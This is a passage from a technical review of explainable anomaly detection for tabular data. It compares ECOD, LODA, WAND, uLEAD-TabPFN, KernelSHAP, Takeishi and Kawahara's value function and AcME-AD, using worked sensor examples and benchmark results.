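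Li and colleagues suggest deciding which terms are large with a cutoff such as $-\ln 0.01$, about 4.61, or a high percentile of the feature's terms. In their example, a malignant sample from a breast cancer dataset with nine features, three features reached the 99th percentile: uniformity of cell size, size of single epithelial cells, and mitoses. This is only one sample, and there is no independent record of which features should have stood out.

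A 1% cutoff also produces false leads when there are many features. With 100 features, an ordinary row has about one term above 4.61 on average. The score can also understate a real fault, because with 1,000 training rows no term can exceed $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, however extreme the value. If the 100 features are independent, ordinary rows have scores that average about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a single broken sensor may barely change a row's rank.

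### A correlation anomaly that ECOD misses

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which is correct only for independent features. The two temperature probes are not independent, since their readings have a correlation of 0.9. If A reads 1 and B reads −1, each reading is one standard deviation from its mean, and about 16% of rows are at least as extreme in the same direction. But the readings differ by 2, which is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of their difference. If the readings are Gaussian, a gap that large occurs in about one row in 130,000.

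A reading in the most extreme 16% adds 1.84 to the sum for its own tail and 0.17 to the sum for the opposite tail, so the conflicting row scores 2.01 on both the low and the high sum. A row where both probes read 1 scores 3.68, although it is ordinary. At best the two rows tie, if skewness happens to select the high tail for A and the low tail for B.

ECOD's explanation can't help here, because the row never raises an alert. In Diop's simulations with planted correlation anomalies, ECOD had a ROC-AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Li and colleagues leave relations between features to future work. They also note that ECOD is not designed for data with several modes, where an anomaly can lie in neither tail. For example, if a machine runs at two speeds, ECOD would score a speed halfway between them as typical.

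### LODA: projections with and without a feature

LODA can detect some correlation anomalies because it scores combinations of features. Tomáš Pevný proposed it in 2015, and anlearn's *LODA*, the documentation of one implementation, lists the ability to explain anomalies among its main advantages. Training has three steps:

1. Draw a random vector $w$ with about $\sqrt d$ nonzero entries, each from a standard Gaussian distribution.
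2. Compute the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ for every training row and build a histogram of the results.
3. Repeat this for $k$ vectors.

For a new row, each histogram estimates the probability $\hat p_i$ of the row's weighted sum, and the anomaly score is the average of $-\ln \hat p_i$ over all $k$ projections.

Since each projection leaves out most features, LODA can compare projections that use feature $j$ with projections that don't. If the row looks much more unusual when the feature is present, the feature is probably important. LODA measures this with a one-tailed two-sample t-test:

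$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j - \bar\mu_j}{\sqrt{s_j^2/n_j + \bar s_j^2/\bar n_j}}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $s_j^2$ are the mean and variance of $-\ln \hat p_i$ over the projections that use feature $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of those projections. The barred symbols are the same quantities for the projections that do not use it.

With 16 features, each projection uses four, so about 25 of 100 projections include airflow. If those 25 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, while the other 75 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, then $t$ is about 4.8. The test reuses probabilities from scoring, so it takes very little extra computation. Because the projections are sparse, LODA can also score a row with a missing reading by skipping every projection that uses it.

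A t-value measures the strength of the evidence that a feature matters, not its share of the score. With four times as many projections and the same means and variances, $t$ would double to 9.6. The values can rank the features of one row, but their sum has no meaning.

LODA is also less sensitive to correlation anomalies than its use of combinations might suggest. With 16 features, a given pair appears together in only 5% of projections. The conflict between the probes shows up only if their weights also have opposite signs, which happens half the time. So only two or three projections in 100 would show anything unusual, and averaging over all projections would dilute the signal. Adding projections makes the result more stable but doesn't increase that share.

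### WAND: directions that expose an anomaly

Diop's detector, WAND, also projects rows onto random directions, but it gives weight only to directions along which some row stands out. For a direction $u$ of length 1, it computes $u \cdot x$ for every row $x$ and measures how far each result lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. Anomalies can distort the median and the MAD arbitrarily only if they make up at least half of the rows.

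If $r_i(u)$ is row $i$'s distance from the median in MADs, the row's excess is

$$\tau_i(u) = \max\{0,\ |r_i(u)| - c(n)\}, \qquad c(n) = \sqrt{2\ln n} + \frac{\ln 2}{\sqrt{2 \ln n}}.$$

The baseline $c(n)$ is meant to approximate how far out the most extreme of $n$ normal rows would lie. WAND also computes a measure of excess from the gaps between neighbouring projected values, and uses the larger of the two. This helps when the normal data have several modes.

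The baseline relies on an assumption about the tails of normal data. Diop assumes they are sub-Gaussian, meaning that in every direction they shrink at least as fast as those of some Gaussian distribution. Formally, for centred normal data $X$ there is a $\sigma$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda\, u\cdot X}\bigr] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2} \quad \text{for every direction } u \text{ and every number } \lambda.$$

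Any bounded measurement satisfies this, but quantities with power-law tails don't. Payment amounts may have such tails, since a few legitimate payments can be enormous. In simulations with heavy-tailed normal data, WAND still detected anomalies better than Isolation Forest and ECOD. When the normal data followed a Student t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, WAND's ROC-AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.86 for Isolation Forest and 0.75 for ECOD.

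The published baseline seems too low even for Gaussian data. For 1,000 rows, $c(n)$ is 3.9 MADs, or only 2.6 standard deviations, so about nine ordinary rows would exceed it in any given direction. The weights largely make up for this. WAND simulates Gaussian data with the same covariance, finds the largest excess in each direction, and takes the 95th percentile as a threshold. A direction in the real data normally gets weight only if its largest excess exceeds that threshold, and the weight grows with the difference.

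The score of row $i$ is $\sum_k \omega_k\tau_i(u_k)$, where $\omega_k$ is the weight of direction $u_k$ and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. WAND calculates one such score from 1,024 random directions and another from the feature axes, rescales both, and adds a quarter of the second to the first. The axes help WAND find anomalies in a single feature.

The directions that give a row its score also provide the explanation. Feature $j$ gets

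$$a_{ij} = \sum_k \omega_k\,\tau_i(u_k)\,|u_{k,j}|\,|x_{ij} - m_j|,$$

where $m_j$ is the feature's median. A feature ranks high if it has a large entry in the directions that expose the row and its own value is far from the median. Dividing by the total turns the attributions into shares.

For the conflicting probes, neither axis gives any excess, because each reading is only 1.5 MADs from its median. Along the direction (0.71, −0.71), which measures the difference between the probes, the row is 6.6 MADs from the median, which gives an excess of 2.7. About one random direction in five is close enough to this one to expose the row, and the probes share the attribution about equally. Useful directions become rarer as the number of features grows. Diop proves a bound on how many directions are enough to expose every sufficiently clear anomaly, but the bound grows quickly with the number of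 features. In practice, 1,024 directions worked reasonably well even on data with hundreds of features.

Because of the factor $|x_{ij} - m_j|$, a feature at its median gets no attribution even if it is the faulty one. The Mahalanobis values have the same drawback. WAND also labels each feature too high or too low by comparing it with its median, which can mislead. For example, if A reads 1 when B reads 3, A is too low for that value of B, but WAND would label it too high because 1 is above A's median.

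### uLEAD-TabPFN: predicting each value from the others

Comparing a reading with the value predicted from the other readings avoids that problem. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes these predictions with TabPFN, a neural network trained on many synthetic tables. Given some example rows, TabPFN can predict one column from the others without further training.

The detector first converts the $d$ features into $p$ new variables with a linear encoder, $z = Wx + b$. For each variable $z_j$, TabPFN then predicts a mean $\hat\mu_j$ from the other variables, using up to 500 normal rows as examples. A small separate network estimates the variance $\hat\sigma_j^2$ to expect around that prediction. The score is the average squared error relative to this variance:

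$$s(x) = \frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{(z_j - \hat\mu_j)^2}{\hat\sigma_j^2}.$$

With accurate estimates, each term averages about 1 over normal rows. Suppose the encoder leaves the two probes' readings unchanged and the predictions are ideal. When A reads 1 and B reads −1, the detector predicts −0.9 for A and 0.9 for B. Both terms are then 19, so the row is clearly anomalous. When A reads 2 and B reads 0, the terms are about 21 and 17. The probes contribute almost equally to the score, as they did with Takeishi's Shapley values.

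A real encoder mixes the features, so the terms have to be translated back into features. Lu and colleagues argue that this translation directly gives faithful feature attributions because the encoder is linear, which seems too strong. The matrix $W$ shows how much each feature contributes to $z_j$, but features also affect the score through $\hat\mu_j$ and $\hat\sigma_j^2$, which are nonlinear functions of the other variables. A large error in $z_j$ may therefore come from a faulty feature that affected only the prediction of $z_j$, not $z_j$ itself.

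The main example is Wilt, a dataset of satellite measurements in which diseased trees are the anomalies. For high-scoring trees, near-infrared reflectance and variation in panchromatic brightness usually contributed most to the score. The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.975, while most other methods were below 0.75.

The encoder improved detection as well as efficiency. The Wilt dataset has only five features, and the encoder didn't reduce their number, but removing it still lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.47. Training made the variables easier to predict from one another, raising the average share of variance explained from 65% to 99%. This helps detection but may make the explanation harder to read, because a fault in one feature can disturb several predictions at once.

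### Whether a built-in explanation costs accuracy

Diop compared WAND with 16 other unsupervised detectors by mean rank (lower is better) on 47 datasets from ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection.

| Detector | Built-in explanation | Mean ROC-AUC | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAND | Yes | 0.777 | 5.64 |
| Isolation Forest | No | 0.762 | 6.04 |
| ECOD | Yes | 0.744 | 7.79 |
| PCA | No | 0.741 | 7.81 |
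| LODA | Yes | 0.655 | 10.13 |

WAND had the best averages, but the leading methods are not statistically distinguishable. In Diop's test, mean ranks must differ by at least 3.60 to count as different, so even ECOD is not reliably worse than WAND, though LODA is. Diop therefore claims that WAND matches the leading methods in detection, and presents its explanations, which did better than SHAP's in the same paper, as the main benefit.

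WAND's lead of 0.015 over Isolation Forest also depends on the number of random directions and the choice of datasets. Changing the number of directions moved WAND's average between 0.764 and 0.778. On a subset of 16 datasets that Diop used to test deep learning detectors, Isolation Forest scored higher, with 0.854 to WAND's 0.821.

ECOD's ranking also depends on the test. Li and colleagues reported a mean ROC-AUC of 0.825 for ECOD and 0.809 for Isolation Forest on 30 datasets, reversing the order Diop found. The choice of datasets can't be the whole reason, because the results also differ on Waveform, which both studies used. ECOD scored 0.787 there in Li's study and 0.603 in Diop's, while Isolation Forest scored 0.681 and 0.705. Differences in software or data preparation may explain the gap.

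uLEAD-TabPFN came third on 57 ADBench datasets, with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.808. It did best among the methods on datasets with more than 20 features, but only seventh best on smaller ones. Lu and colleagues trained it on normal rows only, whereas WAND learns from data that include the anomalies, so these results aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

Nothing in these results suggests that a built-in explanation must lower average accuracy, although a detector restricted to single features does miss correlation anomalies. Accuracy on any one dataset can still depend heavily on the choice of detector. In Diop's results, WAND scored 0.885 and Isolation Forest 0.767 on a dataset of spoken vowels, but on one of handwritten digits WAND scored 0.576 and Isolation Forest 0.733.

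## Shapley values for any anomaly score

An external method can explain alerts from a detector that has no built-in explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced one such method, KernelSHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It estimates Shapley values for any model that returns a number.

### From subsets to a linear model

KernelSHAP explains one row as follows:

1. Draw a subset $S$ of the features to treat as known.
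2. Combine the row with each background row in turn, taking the features in $S$ from the row being explained and the rest from the background row.
3. Score all these mixed rows with the detector. Their average score is the estimate of $v(S)$.
4. Repeat for many subsets.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts $v(S)$ from which features are in $S$. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The last step is a weighted least-squares fit, which minimises

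$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \varphi_0 - \sum_{i\in S}\varphi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and every subset included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Other weights give different coefficients. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the model must match both exactly. As a result, $\varphi_0$ is the average background score, and the values add up to the row's score minus that average.

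The two temperature probes show how the fit works. Probe A reads 2 and B reads 0, and the marginal averages were 0.10 with neither known, 2.50 with only A, 0.50 with only B, and 2 with both. So $\varphi_0$ is 0.10 and the two values must add up to 1.90. The single-probe subsets give 2.40 for A and 0.40 for B, which add up to 2.80, or 0.90 too much. Both subsets have the same weight, so the fit subtracts 0.45 from each value, leaving 1.95 and −0.05. These are the Shapley values from the earlier table.

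With more features, the weights favour very small and very large subsets. With 12 features, a subset with one known feature has 252 times the weight of a subset with six. The small and large subsets show what a feature adds when almost none or almost all of the others are known.

### What the queries cost

A common setting is to sample $2d + 2048$ subsets. For the ventilation unit's 12 readings, that is 2,072 subsets, and with 100 background rows the detector must score 207,200 mixed rows to explain a single alert. Doubling either the number of subsets or the number of background rows doubles that total.

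Sampling subsets is still more efficient than estimating each feature's Shapley value separately, as Takeishi did for PCA. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that every sampled subset helps estimate the values of all the features.

Users often shrink the background to save time, for example by replacing it with a few cluster centres. With eight centres, explaining the same alert takes 16,576 scores. Sampling fewer subsets also saves time but makes the values noisier. This noise is easy to overlook because the fit forces the values to add up to the correct total even when the individual values are inaccurate.

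### Explaining an autoencoder

In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) applied KernelSHAP to autoencoders, whose anomaly score is the reconstruction error. They used it to explain why the autoencoder reconstructed certain features badly, rather than to divide the total error among the features.

Their method first selects the features with the largest errors, until these account for a chosen share of the total error (80% in their display for users). KernelSHAP then explains the reconstructed value of each selected feature. A feature that pushed the reconstruction away from the actual value counts as contributing to the anomaly, and one that pushed it closer counts as offsetting it.

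One of their examples is a large painkiller prescription for a 30-year-old patient who has no other illnesses and was recently in a car accident. The autoencoder reconstructs a much smaller amount. The patient's age, good health and prescription five days earlier all contribute to the anomaly, while the accident offsets it. A pharmacist learns more from this than from a note that the amount is unusual.

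Antwarg and colleagues also tried explaining the total error directly. In most cases, the features with the highest Shapley values also had the largest raw errors. The researchers found this reassuring, but it also means that users often learned little from thousands of extra queries beyond what the autoencoder's own errors already showed.

They tested the method on 15,000 warranty claims from a car manufacturer, with 1,000 features each. Experts reviewed the 114 most anomalous claims, and in over 85% of them, the first one to three explanatory features made clear why the claim was anomalous. The four experts interviewed afterwards said the explanations helped most with complicated claims. The experts had no list of raw errors for comparison, so the study can't show how much more useful KernelSHAP was than the raw errors alone.

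Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where the correct explanations were known. Normal rows followed the rules $x_5 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_6 = x_3 + x_4$, and the researchers broke one rule in each of 5,000 rows by changing $x_5$ or $x_6$. With autoencoders built by hand to follow the rules, the method found all three features of the broken rule in all but seven rows. With a larger background, it found them in every row. An explanation counted as correct if it included all three features, so the test shows that the method finds the broken rule, not that it identifies the changed feature.

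### Mixed rows that could never occur

KernelSHAP uses the marginal approach. Lundberg and Lee present this as an approximation to the conditional average that is valid when features are independent. When features are correlated, the marginal approach creates implausible rows, as it did for the two probes.

The rule $x_5 = x_1 + x_2$ shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the detector's score is $(x_5 - x_1 - x_2)^2$, and in normal rows $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A row with $x_1 = 0.35$ and $x_2 = 0.24$ should have $x_5 = 0.59$, but a fault has changed it to 0.9. The average scores over a large background are:

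| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0.106 |
| $x_2$ | 0.151 |
| $x_5$ | 0.177 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.335 |
| $x_1$ and $x_5$ | 0.086 |
| $x_2$ and $x_5$ | 0.109 |
| All three | 0.096 |

The Shapley values are 0.047 for $x_1$, 0.081 for $x_2$ and −0.031 for $x_5$. The altered feature, $x_5$, is the only one that seems to make the row more normal.

The cause is the row of the table where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known. Both readings are correct, but KernelSHAP combines them with $x_5$ values from unrelated rows, and those values average 1. The resulting rows are impossible and score 3.5 times as high as the real anomaly, so revealing the faulty reading of 0.9 lowers the score. No explainer could identify the wrong reading from these three alone, but an equal split would at least not be misleading.

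Antwarg and colleagues' results suggest the same problem. They replaced the features that explained an anomaly with their average values, expecting the anomaly score to fall. But on network attacks, the mean score rose from 0.0005 to 0.0006, and replacing a random set of features raised it to 0.0017. Each average value is ordinary on its own, but combined with the row's remaining values, it can make an unusual row even more unusual.

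### How the background changes the answer

The choice of background rows can change which feature the anomaly is attributed to, even when all the rows are normal. In the earlier two-probe example, A reads 2, B reads 0 and the score is $(a-b)^2/2$. The background could be a single row from a mild day, when both probes read 0, or from a hot day, when both read 2.

| Background | Neither known | Only A known | Only B known | Both known | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
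|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild day (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hot day (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both days | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For the same detector and anomaly, A is wrong compared with the mild day and B is wrong compared with the hot day. A larger background averages over such comparisons, so the result depends on its mix of days. With four mild days and one hot day, A gets 1.6 and B gets 0.4.

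A user should therefore choose the background to match the question. To find out why a reading is unusual for a hot day, the user should choose a background of hot days. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on the value function behind the fit. Sampling more subsets reduces the sampling noise but can't correct an unsuitable background.

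### Replacing unknown values with the least suspicious ones

*A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) introduces a value function designed specifically for anomaly scores. The function sets the unknown features to whatever nearby values make the row look most normal. If the score is still high, the known features must be responsible.

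For a detector with score $e$ and a row $x$, the value function is

$$v(S) = \min_{y}\; e(y) \quad\text{such that}\quad y_S = x_S \ \text{ and } \ y \text{ is close to } x.$$

Choosing the size of this neighbourhood by hand would be hard, so in practice the method penalises distance instead. It finds the $y$ that minimises

$$e(y) + \frac{\gamma}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\operatorname{dist}(y_i, x_i),$$

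where $U$ is the set of unknown features, and then takes $e(y)$ as the value of $S$. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the unknown features stay near their original values.

This removes the impossible rows from the example with $x_5 = x_1 + x_2$. If only one or two features are known, the others can always move to satisfy the rule, so the score is 0. It rises to 0.096 only when all three are known, which gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.032. For the probes, A and B get 1 each, without any background data. (These figures ignore the small effect of the distance penalty.)

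The method can also single out a feature when the evidence supports it. In the earlier PCA example with loadings (1, 1, 2), the row (0, 0, 3) gets values of 0.23, 0.23 and 0.53 after division by three. Takeishi's conditional averages gave almost the same values, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.51, but required a Gaussian model. Takeishi and Kawahara also doubt that conditional averages are reliable for anomalies, because a model of normal data may predict poorly from abnormal readings.

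### A cheaper approximation

Running a separate minimisation for every subset quickly becomes too slow. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore run only $d + 1$ of them, one with no features known and one with each feature known alone. For a larger subset, they fill the unknown features with an average of the relevant solutions:

$$y_U = \frac{1}{|S|+1}\Bigl(\hat y_U(\varnothing) + \sum_{i\in S}\hat y_U(\{i\})\Bigr).$$

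Here $\hat y(\varnothing)$ is the solution with nothing known, and $\hat y(\{i\})$ is the solution with only feature $i$ known. The paper's equation repeats the first term for every feature in $S$, which seems to be a mistake, because the text describes a plain average.

The approximation can miss the minimum. In the probe example, the search with neither reading fixed might move both to 1, while the search with A fixed at 2 moves B to 2. Averaging the two values for B gives 1.5, which produces a score of 0.125 instead of 0. The two probes still get equal Shapley values, because the same error occurs when B is fixed instead of A.

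On breast cancer data with nine features, the approximation cut the time per row from 278 to 7.1 seconds for one detector and from 1,070 to 18.4 seconds for another. The accuracy of the explanations hardly changed.

### Why it doesn't work directly on an Isolation Forest

The minimisation follows the gradient of the score, which shows how to change each feature to make the row look more normal. An Isolation Forest's score is piecewise constant and changes only when a value crosses a split, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction.

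The value function is still well defined for a forest, and a search that uses only scores could look for the minimum. Takeishi and Kawahara didn't test this, and their detectors were all Gaussian mixtures or autoencoders. As published, the method is therefore less general than KernelSHAP, which needs no gradients.

### Tests with one altered feature

In the 2023 revision of their paper, Takeishi and Kawahara altered one feature in each of many normal rows and checked where each explainer ranked that feature. They scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, then moved the chosen one up or down by between 1 and 2. In the Lympho dataset, which has only yes-or-no features, they flipped the value instead.

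Their measure was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the altered feature's rank. A feature ranked first counts as 1, second as 0.5 and fourth as 0.25.

The table shows the results for a Gaussian mixture, a detector that models normal rows as several Gaussian clusters and gives high scores to rows in low-density regions. The per-feature scores measure how unusual each value is on its own. Standard KernelSHAP used eight cluster centres as its background, and the other version used the eight training rows nearest to the row being explained. The random-ranking column shows the average result of guessing.

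| Dataset | Features | Random ranking | Per-feature scores | KernelSHAP, cluster centres | KernelSHAP, nearest rows | Takeishi and Kawahara's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| BreastW | 9 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| U2R | 10 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Lympho | 59 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Musk | 166 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
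| Arrhythmia | 274 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The new method was best or tied for best among these four on every dataset except U2R. But most of its advantage over standard KernelSHAP disappears when KernelSHAP uses the nearest rows as its background. On Musk, changing only the background raised KernelSHAP's result from 0.20 to 0.92.

Nearest rows probably work well because they resemble the altered row in almost every feature, so mixing their values with its own produces fewer impossible combinations. This advantage may shrink when a fault affects many features, since the nearest normal rows could then be quite different from what the row should have been.

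On Lympho, both versions of KernelSHAP performed exactly at chance with every detector, as they would if every feature had received the same value. This may reflect a problem with the software or its settings rather than a weakness of the method.

The per-feature scores failed on Musk because they ignore correlations. A shift of one or two standard deviations is fairly ordinary for a single feature and stands out only when compared with the other 165 features. With an autoencoder as the detector, the new method's extra computation often gained little over the raw reconstruction errors. Both reached 0.98 on Musk. Across the six datasets, the raw errors did about as well as the new method on four, a little worse on U2R (0.84 against 0.89) and clearly worse on BreastW (0.67 against 0.77).

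Of the detectors, DAGMM, which combines an autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture, was the hardest to explain. The new method scored between 0.17 and 0.71 on DAGMM. On Musk it scored 0.28, while KernelSHAP with nearest rows scored 0.47.

### Real anomalies

Takeishi and Kawahara didn't know which features were responsible for the real anomalies. As a substitute for this information, they trained a classifier on labelled normal and anomalous rows, used KernelSHAP to find the feature that contributed most to its predictions, and checked where the other explainers ranked that feature.

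With the Gaussian mixture, their method scored 0.91 on Thyroid but only 0.04 on Musk, where standard KernelSHAP scored 0.05. A much simpler method, which ranks features by how far they move when all of them are free to change, scored about 0.64 on Musk. Takeishi and Kawahara couldn't explain this. The simple method's result was almost identical for all four detectors, so it may depend little on how any of them works.

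This test is weak evidence either way. The feature that best separates two known groups isn't necessarily the one that made a particular row unusual, and the reference answers came from KernelSHAP, whose results depend on the background data it is given. Takeishi and Kawahara recommend using several explainers together, since none was best in every case.

### When one term is enough

Blum and colleagues ask whether finding a faulty sensor requires computing the whole Shapley sum. In their model, $v(S)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability density of the readings in $S$ under normal conditions, so improbable readings get high values.

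If the sensors are independent, the density of a group of readings is the product of the individual densities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Adding sensor $i$ to any group then changes the value by the same amount:

$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) = -\ln f_i(x_i) = v(\{i\}).$$

The Shapley value averages these identical changes, so it equals the single term $v(\{i\})$. A test that flags a sensor when its Shapley value exceeds the best threshold therefore flags the same sensors as one that uses $v(\{i\})$. Computing the single term requires one density per sensor, while computing the Shapley value requires a density for every group of sensors. In simulations with 20 million samples, the two tests had identical error rates in all 12 settings.

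### Blame for the healthy sensor

When sensors are correlated, the Shapley value can flag a sensor that works perfectly. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added an error to sensor 2 only. As the error grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged sensor 1 approached 100%.

The formula for two sensors shows why:

$$\varphi_1 = \tfrac12\,v(\{1\}) + \tfrac12\bigl(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr).$$

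The first part measures how unusual sensor 1 is by itself. The second measures how unusual it is given sensor 2, so a false reading on sensor 2 makes sensor 1 look wrong. With Gaussian readings in units of their standard deviation, and leaving out constants,

$$\varphi_1 = \frac14\Bigl(x_1^2 + \frac{(x_1 - 0.8x_2)^2}{0.36}\Bigr).$$

This value averages 0.5 in normal operation. If sensor 1 reads 0 and sensor 2 wrongly reads 5, it rises to 11.1, because a reading of 5 on sensor 2 predicts 4 on sensor 1. As the fault grows, the value will eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

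The faulty sensor still ranks first, with a value of 23.6. With two sensors, $\varphi_2 - \varphi_1$ always equals $v(\{2\}) - v(\{1\})$, so the Shapley values rank the sensors in the same order as the single terms. In this Gaussian model, a single faulty sensor ranks first among any number of sensors if its fault is large enough, because only groups that include it become less probable as the fault grows. The failure therefore affects decisions about each sensor separately, but a technician who checks sensors in order of their Shapley values would still start with the right one.

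The single term avoids the false alarm only because it ignores the other sensor, so it also misses correlation anomalies, as ECOD does. In their simulation with correlated sensors, Blum and colleagues measured how often each test wrongly flagged the healthy sensor but not how often it missed the faulty one, so the results don't show which test is better overall.

### How far the critique reaches

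Blum and colleagues also prove that one term is enough for any value function that assigns a group the sum of its members' values, whether or not the function involves probabilities. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP when the detector's score is a sum of terms, one per feature. Each Shapley value is then the feature's own term minus that term's background average, so KernelSHAP can compute them all from $d$ subsets with one known feature each.

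Even when features are independent, one term of the Shapley sum may not match the whole sum. For example, an Isolation Forest can isolate a row that is extreme on two independent features by splitting on either of them, so the second feature adds less once the first is known. The forest's score is therefore not a sum of separate terms for each feature.

The false alarm on the healthy sensor also depends on the value function. Suppose the detector's score is the negative log of the two sensors' joint density, and KernelSHAP explains it with a large background of normal rows. When sensor 1 reads 0 and sensor 2 wrongly reads 5, KernelSHAP gives the healthy sensor −0.5 and the faulty one 34.2. But if sensor 2 is stuck at 0 while sensor 1 correctly reads 2, the healthy sensor gets 5.1 and the faulty one −0.5. Like the Mahalanobis Shapley values, KernelSHAP gives the higher value to the sensor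 whose reading is far from average.

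## Faster black-box explainers: changing one feature at a time and fitting simpler models

With the settings described earlier, KernelSHAP needs 207,200 scores to explain one alert from the ventilation unit's 12 readings. An explainer can avoid most of that work by changing only one feature at a time. It can also fit a simpler model to the detector's output and take the explanation from that model.

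### AcME-AD's four sub-scores

*AcME-AD* (Zaccaria, Dandolo and colleagues, 2024) measures how far each feature can move the anomaly score when changing it alone. It adapts *AcME* (Dandolo, Masiero and colleagues, 2021), an explainer for regression and classification models. AcME-AD needs only the detector's scores and threshold.

1. Rescale the anomaly score to run from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5. Call the rescaled score $f$.
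2. Take the row $x$ and replace feature $j$ with each of a set of quantiles of that feature in the data, from the lowest value to the highest. Leave all other features alone.
3. Score these altered rows, and note the lowest score $m_j$ and the highest score $M_j$.
4. Repeat for every feature.

In one test, Zaccaria and colleagues used 70 quantiles. For 12 readings, that means scoring 840 altered rows, 0.4% of the number KernelSHAP scores. For a categorical feature, the method tries each value that occurs in the data.

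Four sub-scores, each between 0 and 1, summarise the results for a feature:

- Delta is the full range of the score, $D_j = M_j - m_j$.
- Ratio is the position of the actual score within that range, $R_j = (f(x) - m_j)/D_j$. It equals 1 if no other value of the feature would make the row look more unusual.
- Change, $C_j$, is 1 if replacing the feature can move the row across the threshold, and 0 otherwise.
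- Distance to change, $Q_j$, is 1 minus the smallest shift that crosses the threshold, measured in quantiles. Moving a reading from the 95th percentile to the 65th is a shift of 0.30. If no value crosses the threshold, $Q_j$ is 0.

The feature's importance is a weighted sum. With the default weights, it is

$$I_j = 0.3\,D_j + 0.2\,R_j + 0.3\,C_j + 0.2\,Q_j.$$

Users can choose other weights, as long as none is negative and they add up to 1. For a global explanation, AcME-AD sums each feature's importance over all the rows the detector flags.

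Suppose a row has a rescaled score of 0.62 and three features:

| Feature | Range of the score | Delta | Ratio | Change | Distance to change | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 to 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.683 |
| B | 0.61 to 0.62 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.203 |
| C | 0.55 to 0.62 | 0.07 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.221 |

Feature A is clearly the most important, because changing it can turn off the alert. But B gets nearly as much importance as C, even though changing C moves the score seven times as far. Ratio gives both features the full 0.2 because it compares the score with each feature's own range, however narrow. Delta is larger for C, but it adds only 0.021, compared with 0.003 for B.

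This also happens with real detectors. When Zaccaria and colleagues explained an Isolation Forest's alerts on the glass data, Delta reached only about 0.04 and so added at most about 0.012, while Ratio ranged from 0 to 1 and could add up to 0.2. The default ranking therefore depends mostly on Ratio when no feature can cross the threshold. For many purposes, a better measure would be Delta times Ratio, which is how far the score can fall. It is 0.21 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.07 for C.

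The threshold also has a large effect. If changing C could lower the score only to 0.501, C's importance would be 0.236. If changing C could lower the score to 0.499, crossing the threshold 0.30 quantiles away, its importance would be 0.676. A slightly different threshold can therefore change the features' importance ranking even when the detector's scores stay the same.

The choice of rescaling in step 1 can also change the ranking. In the two-probe example, A reads 2, B reads 0 and the score is $(a-b)^2/2 = 2$. Suppose the threshold is 1 and both probes' readings range from −3 to 3. Replacing A can raise the score to 4.5, while replacing B can raise it to 12.5, by pairing an A of 2 with a B of −3. That pair would practically never occur, but it gives B the larger Delta. Ratio and Distance to change favour A. If the rescaled score is $e/(e+1)$ for a raw score $e$, A ranks first, with 0.90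 to B's 0.88. If it instead rises linearly to 0.5 at the threshold and then linearly to 1 at a raw score of 12.5, B ranks first, with 0.86 to A's 0.85. These probes should nearly tie, but which one ranks first depends on the arbitrary choice of rescaling.

### The what-if plot

AcME-AD also draws all the altered scores in one plot. Each feature has a horizontal line, with the most important feature at the top, and each quantile is a small bubble placed at the score it would produce. The bubbles run from blue for low quantiles to green for high ones. A larger bubble marks the row's actual value, and two vertical lines mark its actual score and the threshold. A technician can see whether a reading is high or low and which way it would have to move.

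Zaccaria, Masiero and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Efficient and Flexible Interpretability of Data-driven Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes*, used the plot on data from a simulated chemical plant with 52 features. In one alert, the separator temperature was very high. Lowering it made the row normal, but lowering it further made the row anomalous again. A single importance value can't show that the normal range lies between two anomalous ones.

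Their second example was an hour of data from a packaging machine, with LODA as the detector. Four of the 162 features could each turn off the alert:

- The number of alarms in that hour was among the highest in the data, and a slight reduction was enough.
- The machine had gone from one downtime state to another unusually often, and the score behaved in much the same way.
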